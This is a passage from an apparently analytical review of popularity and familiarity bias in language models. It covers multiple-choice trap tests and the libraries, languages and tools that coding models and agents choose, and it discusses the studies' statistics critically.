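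In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve fame. They argue that a model may choose the option that seems least wrong, even if none is distinctly right. Such a model would almost always choose a name over "None of the above". Similarly, a model given a list of unsuitable libraries may recommend the least unsuitable one when it should reject them all.

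### Commercial models, size and reasoning

Abdallah and colleagues also tested five stronger models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the MuSiQue questions, and accuracy changed in the direction expected from popularity bias. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% at baseline, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. With 874 questions, chance alone would rarely produce drops this large between baseline and trap. The open models scored slightly higher in the trap than at baseline on the same questions.

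Because the stronger models show weaker correlations, Abdallah and colleagues conclude that they are less biased. Judged by accuracy, however, the stronger models appear more biased. This may be because a famous alternative can only draw a model away from an answer it knows, and the open models knew few of these answers.

Claude's accuracy in the trap was 58.7% and its reported rate of high-popularity picks was 50.5%, which add up to more than 100%. That is impossible when the right answer is the least popular option. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or follow a different definition, so the best evidence for popularity bias in PopMCQ needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

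Larger open models answered more questions correctly, but size had little effect on how they responded to famous wrong answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy in the trap rose from 37.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 57.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The correlation changed little, from −0.895 to −0.845, and Abdallah and colleagues infer that the bias persists in larger models. But the design largely fixes that correlation, so the change in accuracy from baseline to trap is more informative. The smallest model lost about one point and the largest gained about two, so neither shows much bias. Post-training made little difference in the one pair they compare, as Mistral-7B and its further-tuned version, Zephyr-7B, both gained just under two points.

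There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps. o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell 5.6 points, from 70.1% to 64.5%. Claude fell 6.4 points and Gemini 7.4, but the differences are too small to attribute to reasoning. Abdallah and colleagues also told four open models to think step by step, which changed their accuracy in the trap by between −4.3 and +3.8 points. That prompt ends at the point where the model must give its answer letter, so the models may have had no room to reason first.

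### Fame balanced against the facts

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, avocided several of these problems by asking models to compare two things by size, such as which of two rivers is longer. Their ten categories also include the heights of buildings, the populations of cities and the capacities of stadiums. They asked about each pair in both orders and in six wordings, three for the larger item and three for the smaller. They also asked each of their ten open models separately for the numbers, such as the length of each river, to see whether it had the knowledge to answer correctly.

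Popular things are often bigger, so a model that picks the larger item because it knows the facts could seem to favour popularity. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected questions so that the larger item is the more popular one in half of them. They balanced three other factors in the same way: which item comes first, which item's name is closer in meaning to words such as "long", and whether the model's own numbers give the right order. All 16 combinations appear equally often, so the effect of one factor can't be mistaken for that of another.

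They express each effect as a *risk ratio*, which for popularity is

RR = accuracy when the larger item is more popular / accuracy when it is less popular

A ratio of 1 means that popularity makes no difference. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of every size. A model that is right 50% of the time when the larger item is less popular would be right 55 to 63% of the time when it is more popular. The order of the two items had a larger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 in one small model. In the largest models, having the right numbers multiplied accuracy by about 1.5.

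This is better evidence than PopMCQ's correlations, but it concerns a slightly different bias. Half of the wordings ask for the smaller item, so a simple preference for famous names would largely cancel out. The remaining bias is a tendency to rate famous things as bigger. Outside a balanced test that is often a sensible guess, and a model that hasn't learned the length of either river has little else to base its answer on.

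Lehmann and colleagues found that the models with 32 billion parameters tended to rely on their own numbers when those were accurate and on cues such as popularity when they were not. The smallest models showed no such pattern, and their comparisons were often wrong even when their numbers were right. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made their answers more consistent with their own numbers. Lehmann and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from a weaker effect of popularity. In many of the reasoning texts they read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

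Cao, Pan and colleagues also found that answer popularity had a relatively minor effect in *The Attribution of Answer Bias in LLM Evaluation*, which studied why models often beat chance on multiple-choice tests even when they see the options without the question. The severity of this bias depended far more on how much of the test had leaked into the training data.

### From factual questions to recommendations

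Popularity can be a reason to choose a software library, since popular libraries tend to have more tutorials and more people who can help, but it is no reason to think that Marguerite of Valois is the right answer to a factual question. An error rate from factual questions therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model recommends the wrong library.

The method applies to recommendations better than the numbers do, but only for the minority of requests where exactly one listed option meets a requirement. Suppose that Polars is the only library in a list of four that can do what a user needs. A tester could list it once with three popular libraries that cannot do the task and once with three obscure ones that cannot, then compare how often the model picks Polars. The unsuitable libraries would have to be equally easy to rule out in both lists, a condition that PopMCQ does not meet.

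PopMCQ also can't measure how familiarity could affect what a model recalls, because a multiple-choice test always shows the right answer, however obscure. Someone who asks for a library usually lists no options, so the model has to recall them. The five models that had to answer the MuSiQue questions unaided produced the right name only about a third of the time. A model may likewise fail to recall, and so not recommend, a suitable but little-known library that it would have picked from a list.

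## Testing open requests for libraries and programming languages

Because an open request has no fixed list of options to shuffle or divide the picks among, a tester can instead ask for working code many times, record which libraries and languages the code uses, and compare the counts with an outside standard. Twist and colleagues compared the counts with reference solutions to the same tasks, rival libraries that were gaining followers faster, and the model's own advice about which option is best.

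Twist and colleagues tested eight models released between November 2022 and November 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and four open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM). By the time they published the final version in July 2026, much stronger models had replaced all eight.

### Counting what the code uses

Twist and colleagues sent each request in a fresh session, at the model's default temperature and without general instructions. Models usually label code with the name of its language, so a short program can read the language from the label. To find libraries, the program searches Python code for lines such as "import pandas" or "from pandas import DataFrame". The researchers checked the program's output by hand on 100 random samples.

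This method counts everything the code imports, whether or not the code needs it. It also counts names that are not libraries. For a database project, the program recorded a library called "models" in 96% of Llama's responses, but "models" is almost certainly another file in the same project. A tester can avoid such errors by checking every name against Python's public package index.

Whether a study counts responses or tasks has a larger effect on the results. For small tasks, Twist and colleagues collected three responses per model and counted a library as used if at least one of the three imported it. Under this rule, a model that imports a library in 30% of its responses at random would be counted as using it in 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of tasks.

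### NumPy and pandas in small tasks

The small tasks come from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with reference solutions. Twist and colleagues removed every task whose description names a library used in its reference solution, which left 525. In one task, the model has to create a dictionary that links letters to lists of random integers, then calculate the mean of each list. Each task description was followed by an instruction to "choose, import and use at least one external library", meaning one that does not come with Python.

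The clearest sign of overuse concerns NumPy, a library for numerical calculation. The reference solutions do without it in 305 tasks, and the models used it in 192 of these, or 63%. But this figure pools all eight models, so a single import in any of 24 responses was enough. If each response had only a 4% chance of importing NumPy, the pooled figure would still be about 62%. The counts for individual models are more informative:

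| Code written by | Tasks with NumPy | Share of these where the reference lacks NumPy | Tasks with pandas | Share of these where the reference lacks pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 220 | – | 232 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 371 | 44% | 255 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 340 | 45% | 259 | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 325 | 44% | 234 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 314 | 42% | 254 | 22% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 303 | 40% | 252 | 23% |
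| Mistral-7B | 243 | 39% | 222 | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 238 | 35% | 237 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 206 | 37% | 210 | 20% |

The study's headline finding is that NumPy use differs from the reference solutions in up to 45% of cases. The 45% figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is a share of the tasks where that model used NumPy, not of all tasks. Five models used NumPy in many more tasks than the reference solutions did, and the other three used it about as often.

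The models did not overuse pandas in total. Each used it in 210 to 259 tasks, close to the 232 in the reference solutions, even though a model had three attempts at every task. The 58% of tasks in which pandas appeared is another pooled figure, and no single model exceeded 49%. (The published counts contain small errors. They credit every model with using Requests, a library for fetching web pages, in 26 or 27 of the 25 tasks whose reference uses it.)

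A reference solution is also only one good way to do a task. A program that imports NumPy to compute a mean gains an unnecessary dependency, but this is often a minor drawback. For example, any program that uses pandas already has NumPy installed, because pandas requires it.

Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. This was about as much variety as the tasks required, since the reference solutions use 34. Twist and colleagues nevertheless see a lack of variety in the models' choices, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

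The result for Polars is more reliable. Across all combinations of model and task, pandas appeared in 1,923 and Polars in none. If the models had used Polars once for every hundred uses of pandas, it would have appeared in about 19. Measured against usage shares, this is a clear bias towards pandas, though pandas isn't necessarily a poor fit for the tasks.

The instruction to use an external library could have caused some of the NumPy overuse. Python's built-in tools can draw random integers and compute their mean, so following the prompt in the dictionary task meant importing an unnecessary library, and NumPy was an obvious candidate. To check this, Twist and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with three other versions of the prompt. One made external libraries optional, one did not mention them, and one told the model to use only the standard library unless strictly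 necessary.

Making external libraries optional in the prompt, or not mentioning them, barely reduced the use of the most common ones and sometimes increased it. Only telling the two models to keep to the standard library clearly reduced it, and the external libraries they still used came from the same familiar set. The original prompt therefore did not create the preference in these two models, though the other six might respond differently.

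### Libraries for new projects

The choice of library matters more at the start of a project, because later code builds on it. Twist and colleagues asked each model to write the initial Python code for five projects, 100 times per project. They based the projects on categories in Awesome Python, a curated list of libraries, so that each project could be built with several different libraries. The table shows averages across the eight models for the libraries that provide each project's main functionality.

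| Project | Most used | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Database | SQLAlchemy, almost 100% | Almost none |
| Web scraper (collects data from web pages) | BeautifulSoup and Requests together, 100% | None in their place |
| Web server | Flask, 88% | FastAPI, 9% |
| Deep learning | TensorFlow, about 70% | PyTorch, about 17% |
| Distributed computing (spreads work over many machines) | Dask, 52% | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |

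Flask dates from 2010 and FastAPI from 2018, and both help programmers build web services. Six of the eight models used Flask in 98 to 100% of their responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku used FastAPI in 23% of its responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it more often than Flask, by 48% to 39%. These two models have the latest training cut-off of the eight, July 2024, so their training data may have included more text about FastAPI. But Mistral-7B, whose listed cut-off is only two months earlier, used Flask every time.

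Twist and colleagues treat FastAPI as a neglected alternative because its stars on GitHub were growing much faster than Flask's. Stars are a weak measure of merit, because people often star projects they don't use, and rapid growth doesn't make a library better for a given server. The star counts run to December 2024, but GPT-3.5-turbo's training text ends in September 2021, so that model's recommendations could not have reflected most of the growth. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that downloads, or the number of other projects that depend on a library, would give a fuller picture.

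A simple preference for old or popular libraries doesn't explain the results for the distributed-computing project. Celery dates from 2009, six years before Dask, and it has more stars and faster growth, yet the models almost never used it. Celery may suit the project less well, since developers mostly use it to run background jobs for websites. Ray also has more stars than Dask. The models used Ray in 16% of responses, but most of those came from Qwen-2.5-Coder, which used it in all 100 of its responses. The other seven models averaged under 4%.

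Models also differed in which of two famous deep learning libraries they used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in every response, while Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM always used TensorFlow. Fame can't explain these opposite choices, so each model must have its own bias toward one library.

### Python in projects that need speed

To test how models choose a programming language, Twist and colleagues first gave them 1,089 small tasks from six existing collections, without naming a language. Python appeared in 90 to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model. This strong default is not obviously a mistake, because Python suits short programs and the requests gave no reason to avoid it.

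The models' choices varied more on one collection, AixBench, whose tasks come from comments that programmers wrote in Java code. Even though these descriptions don't mention Java, Python's share fell to between 39 and 78%, and both Claude models used Java more often than Python. Clues in a task's wording can therefore lead models away from their default language.

Twist and colleagues then chose five projects for which they consider Python a poor choice and languages such as C, C++ and Rust a better one. These languages translate a program into machine instructions before it runs and give the programmer more control over memory. The researchers asked each model for the initial code 100 times.

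| Project | Their objection to Python | Models that used Python most |
|---|---|---|
| Web server for many simultaneous requests | Weak handling of many threads | 2 of 8 |
| Application with a graphical interface for several operating systems | Works inefficiently with each system's own libraries | 4 of 8 |
| Low-latency trading platform | Slow, with little control over memory and hardware | 7 of 8 |
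| Library for running tasks in parallel | A lock lets only one thread run Python code at a time | 7 of 8 |
| Command-line program for system-level work | Little direct control over hardware and memory | 3 of 8 |
| All five | | 23 of 40 |

The finding that Python dominates in "58% of cases" comes from the last row of this table. Each case is one model paired with one project. Eight models and five projects make 40 pairs, and Python was the most used language in 23 of them. This is different from the share of responses in Python, because a pair counts the same whether the model used Python in all 100 responses or in only 53, as Mistral-7B did for the trading platform (its other 47 had no code). JavaScript led in eight pairs. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust.

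The figure also depends heavily on the choice of projects. The trading platform and the parallel library supply 14 of the 23 pairs, so replacing those two projects could raise or lower the total considerably.

Experts could also dispute some of the judgements against Python. The researchers request initial code, and many developers write a first version in Python before they worry about speed. A parallel library can avoid the lock by starting several copies of Python, and recent versions of the language can run without it. For the graphical application, the researchers prefer C and C++, although many developers build such programs in JavaScript or Dart. A stricter test would use a project that clearly rules Python out, such as a browser extension, which browsers run in JavaScript.

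### What models advise and what they write

A model's own advice is a useful standard because it doesn't depend on the testers' opinion of Python. Twist and colleagues asked each model three times to list, in order, the best languages for each project, and averaged the ranks. They then compared this ranking with how often the model used each language in its code. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini gave these answers:

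| Language | Rank in the three lists | Mean rank | Share of code responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 2% |
| Rust | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 0% |
| JavaScript | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 73% |
| C++ | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0% |
| Python | 8, 8, 7 | 7.67 | 28% |

The shares add up to 103% because some responses used more than one language. GPT-4o-mini put Go and Rust at the top of every list, but almost never used Go and never used Rust. It used Python in more than a quarter of its responses, although it ranked Python around eighth.

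To measure agreement over the whole ranking, Twist and colleagues used *Kendall's rank correlation*, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead and discordant if they disagree. The version of the formula that allows for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. As with other rank correlations, τ runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

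GPT-4o-mini's three lists contain 12 languages, which form 66 pairs. It used only three of them in its code, so the other nine tie for last in the usage ranking, giving 36 tied pairs. Of the remaining 30 pairs, 22 are in the same order in both rankings and 8 are in opposite orders. The correlation is therefore (22 − 8) / √(66 × 30), or about 0.31.

The correlation is positive even though GPT-4o-mini rarely followed its main advice, because Go and JavaScript both appear in the code and rank above most of the languages that it listed but never used. These pairs outweigh the disagreement at the top of the rankings. The correlation is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least this far from zero about one time in five.

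Twist and colleagues found no significant correlation between how a model ranked languages and how often it used them, for any model on any language project, and concluded that advice and code show very little consistency. But the test often cannot detect agreement. Suppose a model ranks C first and then writes C in all 100 responses. Its advice and code agree on the best choice, but every other language ties for last in the usage ranking. With so many ties, the usual calculation never reaches significance at the 5% level, however many languages the model lists. In about half of the 40 pairs of model and project, the model used only one language.

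The correlations also understate how closely the libraries the models use match the ones they recommend. For the database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in 99 to 100% of responses, yet none of the eight correlations was significant. For the web server, seven of the eight most often used the library they had ranked first, again without a significant correlation. Across all five library projects, only nine of the 40 correlations were significant, with values from 0.41 to 0.73.

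Comparing the top choices directly avoids the problem. For languages, the top recommendation matched the most used language in only 7 of the 40 pairs, and the other 33 give the contradiction rate of 83%. In five of the milder contradictions, the model mostly used its second choice. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked C++ ahead of Java for the trading platform but mostly wrote Java. In at least nine contradictions, the model used a language outside its own top five, which was Python in eight of those nine.

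Across the 40 pairs, no model ranked Python first, yet Python was the most used language in 23. Rust ranked first in six pairs but never appeared in the code. This is stronger evidence of a default than the 58% alone, because the choice of Python conflicts with the model's own ranking as well as the researchers' judgement.

The difference between the two requests may explain part of the gap. The best language for a finished trading platform may not be the best for a short first version, so a human expert could sensibly recommend C++ but sketch the idea in Python. When Twist and colleagues told two of the models to rank the languages before writing code, the models' code matched their recommendations much more often. Even so, a tester who wants to know which languages a model will use has to count them in the code it writes, because its recommendations can be very different.

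### Temperature and repeat runs

To test whether higher temperatures would make the choice of language more varied, Twist and colleagues repeated the five language projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. For the web server, JavaScript remained GPT-4o-mini's most used language, at 73, 63, 68 and 58% of responses respectively. Qwen's choices became no more varied as the temperature rose.

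GPT-4o-mini used Python for the trading platform in all responses at temperatures up to 1.0, but in only 65% at 1.5. Other languages made up just 1% of the responses at 1.5, so about a third contained no code that the counting program could recognise. This fits the researchers' observation that high temperatures make responses harder to read automatically. A tester who looked only at Python's share could mistake garbled responses for greater variety.

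Even at temperature zero, the choice of language varied, although in principle it should not. GPT-4o-mini still used JavaScript in 73% of its web-server responses and Python in 27%. The likely cause is small rounding differences in how the provider's computers carry out the same calculation. These can change the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and one changed token near the start can decide the language of the whole program.

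The repeat runs also differed from the main experiment in a way that Twist and colleagues do not explain. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the parallel library in C++ in all 100 responses, at a temperature of 0.7. In the repeat, it used Python in 69% of responses at 0.5 and in 56% at 1.0. Neither chance nor temperature can plausibly explain so large a change. The company running the model may have altered it between the experiments, as happened with DeepSeek in the tests by Blankenstein and colleagues.

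Replacing the original result with the repeat would raise the number of pairs in which Python leads from 23 to 24 of 40, or 60%. It would also reduce the matches between advice and code from seven to six, raising the contradiction rate from 83% to 85%. The overall findings would hold, but a perfect score over 100 responses doesn't guarantee a similar score when the test is repeated.

### Agreement between models

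Twist and colleagues compared the models' usage rankings for the small tasks, two models at a time, and found that different models tended to favour similar options. We would expect their rankings to differ more if each model had arbitrary favourites. The median correlation was 0.53 for libraries and 0.54 for languages. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.53 means that two models put about 77% of pairs of libraries in the same order. Every library comparison was statistically significant, as were all but three of the language comparisons.

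For the new projects, only 16% of the correlations between models were significant, but this does not show that the models disagreed. Another 13% were undefined because both models used the same single option every time, which means they agreed completely. The models did differ on some choices, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Agreement between models does not by itself establish popularity bias, because models also agree where popularity can't explain it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. That word is rare in ordinary text, so a preference for common words would not produce this result. Two models that both recommend pandas may likewise do so for reasons that have little to do with how many people use it.

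Newer models still show strong defaults, though the evidence covers different choices. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) ran 23 models as coding agents on the same three TypeScript tasks, for a total of 266 runs. Each family of models had a recognisable set of preferred tools. Most models also added unrequested data fields, but two of the newest GPT models kept to the data structure in the prompt. Three tasks are too few to measure popularity bias, and the differences between families suggest that a shared preference for the most popular tools does not fully explain the defaults.

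Models also use Python in work that a count of finished programs would miss. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* describes five recent models working as agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When the required language was unfamiliar, the agents sometimes put off using it by writing a prototype in Python first. The final code would show the required language but not this preference for Python, so a test of agents also has to count the files and commands they produce along the way.

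## Adding task information and measuring how the pick changes

A model that uses pandas whenever the request leaves the choice open may still switch to Polars when the user gives a reason. To measure this, a tester sends a request with and without one added fact, such as "the table has 200 million rows", and keeps the options, the rest of the wording, the model and the temperature the same. The tester collects many responses to each version, each in a fresh conversation. The difference in how often the model picks each library is the effect of the added fact.

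The two versions of the prompt should differ in only one fact. If a tester adds the size of the table, the team's experience and some existing code all at once, and the model changes its pick, the tester can't tell which addition mattered.

### Measuring the change in odds

Suppose a tester collects 100 responses to each version. Without the added fact, the model picks pandas 90 times and Polars 10 times. With it, the model picks pandas 60 times and Polars 40 times. The *odds* of pandas are the number of pandas picks divided by the number of Polars picks, so they fall from 90/10 = 9 to 60/40 = 1.5, a factor of 6.

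The share of pandas fell by 30 percentage points. Percentage points are easier to picture than odds, but they are misleading when the default is strong. If another model's share of pandas falls from 99% to 94%, the drop is only five points, but the odds fall from 99 to about 16, again by a factor of roughly 6. The fact had about the same effect on both models, but the second started with a much stronger default.

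This follows from the softmax. When a single token decides between two options, the odds of the first over the second are exp((s₁ − s₂)/T), where s₁ and s₂ are their scores and T is the temperature. A fact that narrows the gap between the scores by d divides the odds by exp(d/T), whatever they were before. At a temperature of 1, a factor of 6 means the gap narrowed by about 1.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the same narrowing would divide the odds by 36, so factors measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

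Estimates of the factor are also imprecise. With 100 responses to each version, the 95% confidence interval around a factor of 6 runs from about 3 to 13. If the model picks pandas every time, the odds are infinite, so testers usually add half a pick to each count to make them finite. The factor then depends heavily on how many responses they collected, so they should report the counts too.

### Better fit or just a different pick

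A large change in the odds shows that the model reacted to the added fact, but not that its picks improved. In the invented test, pandas is still the most common pick after the change. That is a poor result if the table is too large for pandas on the user's computer, but harmless if either library could handle it. Before the test, the tester has to decide which option the fact favours, and whether it rules out the others or only makes them less suitable.

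A version with an irrelevant fact, such as the city where the company is based, is also useful. If that fact alone halves the odds of pandas, the number of rows accounts for only the remaining factor of 3. Another version can add a fact that favours pandas, for example that the team's other programs all depend on it. A model that moves towards Polars in all three versions is reacting to the extra text, not to what it means for the task.

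### Existing code in a controlled test

For coding agents, the most important context is usually the existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of its influence on coding conventions, though not on library choices. Four agents had to add a function to a small Python web service that manages tasks and projects. The researchers looked at six choices where either of two options would pass the tests, such as whether the service sends a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1".

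When the researchers removed all comparable code, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files did the opposite, they followed the files in 359 of 360. The odds of choosing the default fell from 359 to 1/359, a factor of about 129,000. A preference that looks absolute in a test without context can therefore almost disappear in a real project.

The result probably overstates how easily an agent would give up a favourite library. In the runs with existing code, the task description told the agents to follow that code's conventions. Sending an identifier as a number or as text also makes little difference to quality, so the agents had no strong reason to depart from the existing code. In four open-source projects, the instructions gave no guidance about the choice, but the agents still matched the nearby code in all 945 classifiable solutions to an error-handling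 problem. They also matched it in 85% of classifiable solutions to a problem about the format of the service's replies.

The location of the code mattered more than the amount. Agents adopted the alternative version in 96% of runs when only the three files that handle tasks used it, and in 4% when only the three files that handle projects did. In one setting, a single example in the file that lists tasks led to adoption in 11 of 15 runs, while examples in both of the other task files led to adoption in no runs. A tester who adds existing code to a request therefore needs to report which files contain the relevant examples, since "the project already uses Polars" can be true of projects with very different adoption rates.

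An explicit rule had a stronger effect than a code example. When every existing file conflicted with the version the researchers wanted, 59 of 60 runs adopted that version if a written rule specified it and gave it priority over existing code. With a code example but no such rule, 38 runs adopted it, and with neither, none did.

### What coding agents pick in different projects

The largest tests of tool choice in existing projects come from Amplifying, a firm that sells private benchmarks to tool makers and helps them get coding agents to pick their products. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents' picks matter, but it publishes its prompts and raw responses, so others can check its counts.

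In the first study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on three models. The requests covered 20 categories of tools, with five wordings for each, such as "i need a database, what should i use", and never named a tool. The agent worked in one of four new projects: a website built with the Next.js framework, a data service in Python, a React application that runs entirely in the browser, and a command-line program. The researchers reset the project after every request.

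The agent's picks depended strongly on the project. For hosting, it always chose Vercel for the two web projects, but chose Railway in 82% of picks for the Python service. For logins, it chose NextAuth.js in 91% of the Next.js picks but always wrote its own code in Python. Changing the wording had less effect. On average, about three quarters of the wordings in a category led to the same top tool, which roughly shows how much picks vary when nothing relevant changes.

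The picks also varied by model. For the library that connects the Next.js project to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its picks, while Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, which is three years younger than Prisma. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data explains such changes, but Amplifying's later report lists the same training cut-off, August 2025, for both models, so something else about their training must have differed.

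Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent picks a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training text. But popularity alone does not explain the results. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's data, received none of the 88 picks in its category, although the agent mentioned it 23 times.

The percentages also leave out 357 responses in which Ong and Vikati could not identify a main tool. In 136 of these, the agent asked a question first, for example about the expected volume of work. Asking may be the best response when a request gives no reason to prefer any option. A second copy of Claude extracted the picks from the responses, and about 85% of the 50 extractions checked by hand were accurate.

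### How much of the change is better fit

Amplifying later repeated the requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and published the results in July 2026 as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The most common pick changed with the project's software stack (its languages and frameworks) in 13 of 20 categories. The table shows six of the categories.

| Category | Next.js website | Python service | React application | Likely reason for a change |
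|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Vitest, 80% | pytest, 100% | Vitest, 80% | Each tool works in only one language |
| Sending email | Resend, 86% | Custom code, 60% | Resend, 47% | The Python server can send its own mail |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 67% | PostgreSQL, 73% | Supabase, 40% | The React project has no server |
| File storage | Cloudflare R2, 40% | Amazon S3, 69% | Supabase Storage, 33% | Unclear for R2 and S3, which do much the same job |
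| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 100% | – | Mantine, 100% | Unclear, since both work in either project |
| Automated builds and releases | GitHub Actions, 100% | GitHub Actions, 100% | GitHub Actions, 100% | No change |

The winner changed in 13 of 20 categories, but this is weaker evidence that the agent adapts to its context than the count suggests, because not all of the changes reflect a real choice. In testing, database libraries and the framework for handling web requests, the winners are tied to one language or framework, so no tool could have won in every project. In error tracking, Sentry won in all three projects in the table, and the category counts as changed only because the agent wrote its own error logging for the command-line program. Each percentage is also based on at most 15 responses, so one or two responses can decide a close category.

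The database and email results are better evidence that the agent considers fit, because it could have made the same pick in every project and had a plausible reason not to. The choice of interface components is harder to judge. Fable picked shadcn/ui in all 11 of its picks for the website and Mantine in all 10 for the React application, although the older models had mostly chosen shadcn/ui for both. The split is too sharp to be due to chance, but Amplifying gives no reason why Mantine would suit the second project better, so the pick may have changed without any improvement in fit.

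The four projects also differ in language, framework, purpose and existing files, so these are not strictly paired tests. To find out which of these properties affects the pick, a tester would have to change one at a time in a single project, for instance by adding a server to the React application.

### Custom code as the most common answer

Fable's most common answer was to write the feature itself rather than use a tool, which it did in 163 of 761 identifiable picks (21.4%). GitHub Actions, the most-picked tool, had 55 picks, but the comparison is a little unfair because custom code can be chosen in almost any category and GitHub Actions in only one. Custom code was still the most common pick in several individual categories, including caching (keeping recent results in memory for quick reuse), where it made up 57% of picks.

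The caching answers show that an agent can know a famous tool and still leave it out. Redis, from 2009, is the standard choice for caching, and Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache. Fable did so 16 times, each time naming Redis as the later replacement. In one response, it explained that a small in-memory cache was enough because the project had no Redis or database and ran as a single process. Choosing a tool to fit the project in this way is the opposite of familiarity bias, at least if bias means choosing the best-known product.

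Custom code rose from 11% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to about 21% with Fable and Opus 4.8 on the same requests and projects. A tester who counted only named products would miss this change. Whether it is an improvement depends on the feature. A custom cache is easy to replace, but a custom login system may have security flaws, and Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at those systems.

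Two agents can choose different tools for the same project. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) covers 1,452 picks by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in five projects. Both agents mostly chose the library Rack::Attack to limit the number of requests in a Ruby on Rails project. Claude Code chose the library APScheduler in 93% of its picks for running scheduled tasks in the Python project, while Codex's most common pick was cron, a scheduler built into many operating systems, at 33%. The two agents had the same most common pick in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those it was custom code.

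*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a June 2026 study protocol, describes a planned test to isolate the effect of one instruction. Agents will read a configuration file that tells them to use external libraries without naming any. The researchers will measure how often agents pick the most common library at each decision. They do not treat equal shares as the ideal, because the candidates are rarely equally suitable.

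### Libraries in agent-written pull requests

Amplifying's projects were new and almost empty, but agents often work in large projects that already have their libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents wrote for 1,832 fairly popular projects on GitHub.

The agents added import statements in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a new dependency, a library that the project did not list before, in only 1.3%. The agents' default choice of library therefore had little effect on most of this work. The true rate of new dependencies may be somewhat higher. Twist and Zhang found them in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, and their program read partial files, in which an added library can be hard to recognise.

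Across all the pull requests, the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow range that models use for small tasks outside a project, and suggest that richer context and greater autonomy lead agents to use more libraries. A simpler explanation is that the 1,832 projects already used many different libraries and the agents imported those, in which case the variety would reflect the developers' choices. The study doesn't compare the agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects, which would help settle this.

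The agents had a freer choice when adding new dependencies. They added 2,128, covering 1,119 different libraries. Much of this variety comes from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects and added many libraries at once. In Python, the most common additions include Requests, NumPy and pandas, which are also familiar from tests without context. These counts can't show whether another library would have suited the projects better.

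### Tools that the model has never seen

A model can hardly recommend a tool that didn't exist when its training ended, but it may still be able to use one. Simon Willison (2026) makes this distinction in a March blog post, *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*. He had expected coding agents to push developers towards the technology best represented in training data, but he gets excellent results with his own brand-new tools by telling the agent to read their help text first. He also finds that agents cope well in projects whose libraries are private or too new for the training data, because they study the existing code, test their own output and correct it.

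Willison observes that, for developers who have already chosen a tool, a model's unfamiliarity with it is a smaller obstacle than it was a few years ago. This change does not help a developer who has never heard of the tool and asks the agent to choose. Willison says that what models recommend is a separate question, and he cites Ong and Vikati's results on it.

Willison reports one expert's experience, and a more systematic test suggests that success depends on the model and the instructions. For *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), researchers gave eight models a library and a short prompt that asked them to use it and write little code. In 24% of trials, the agent never opened the library's files. More capable models used the library more. Willison's prompts tell the agent exactly which help text to read, which may explain part of the difference. Documentation can thus make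 an unfamiliar tool usable, but a tester should check that the agent read it before concluding that it had no effect.

### Concentration on a few providers

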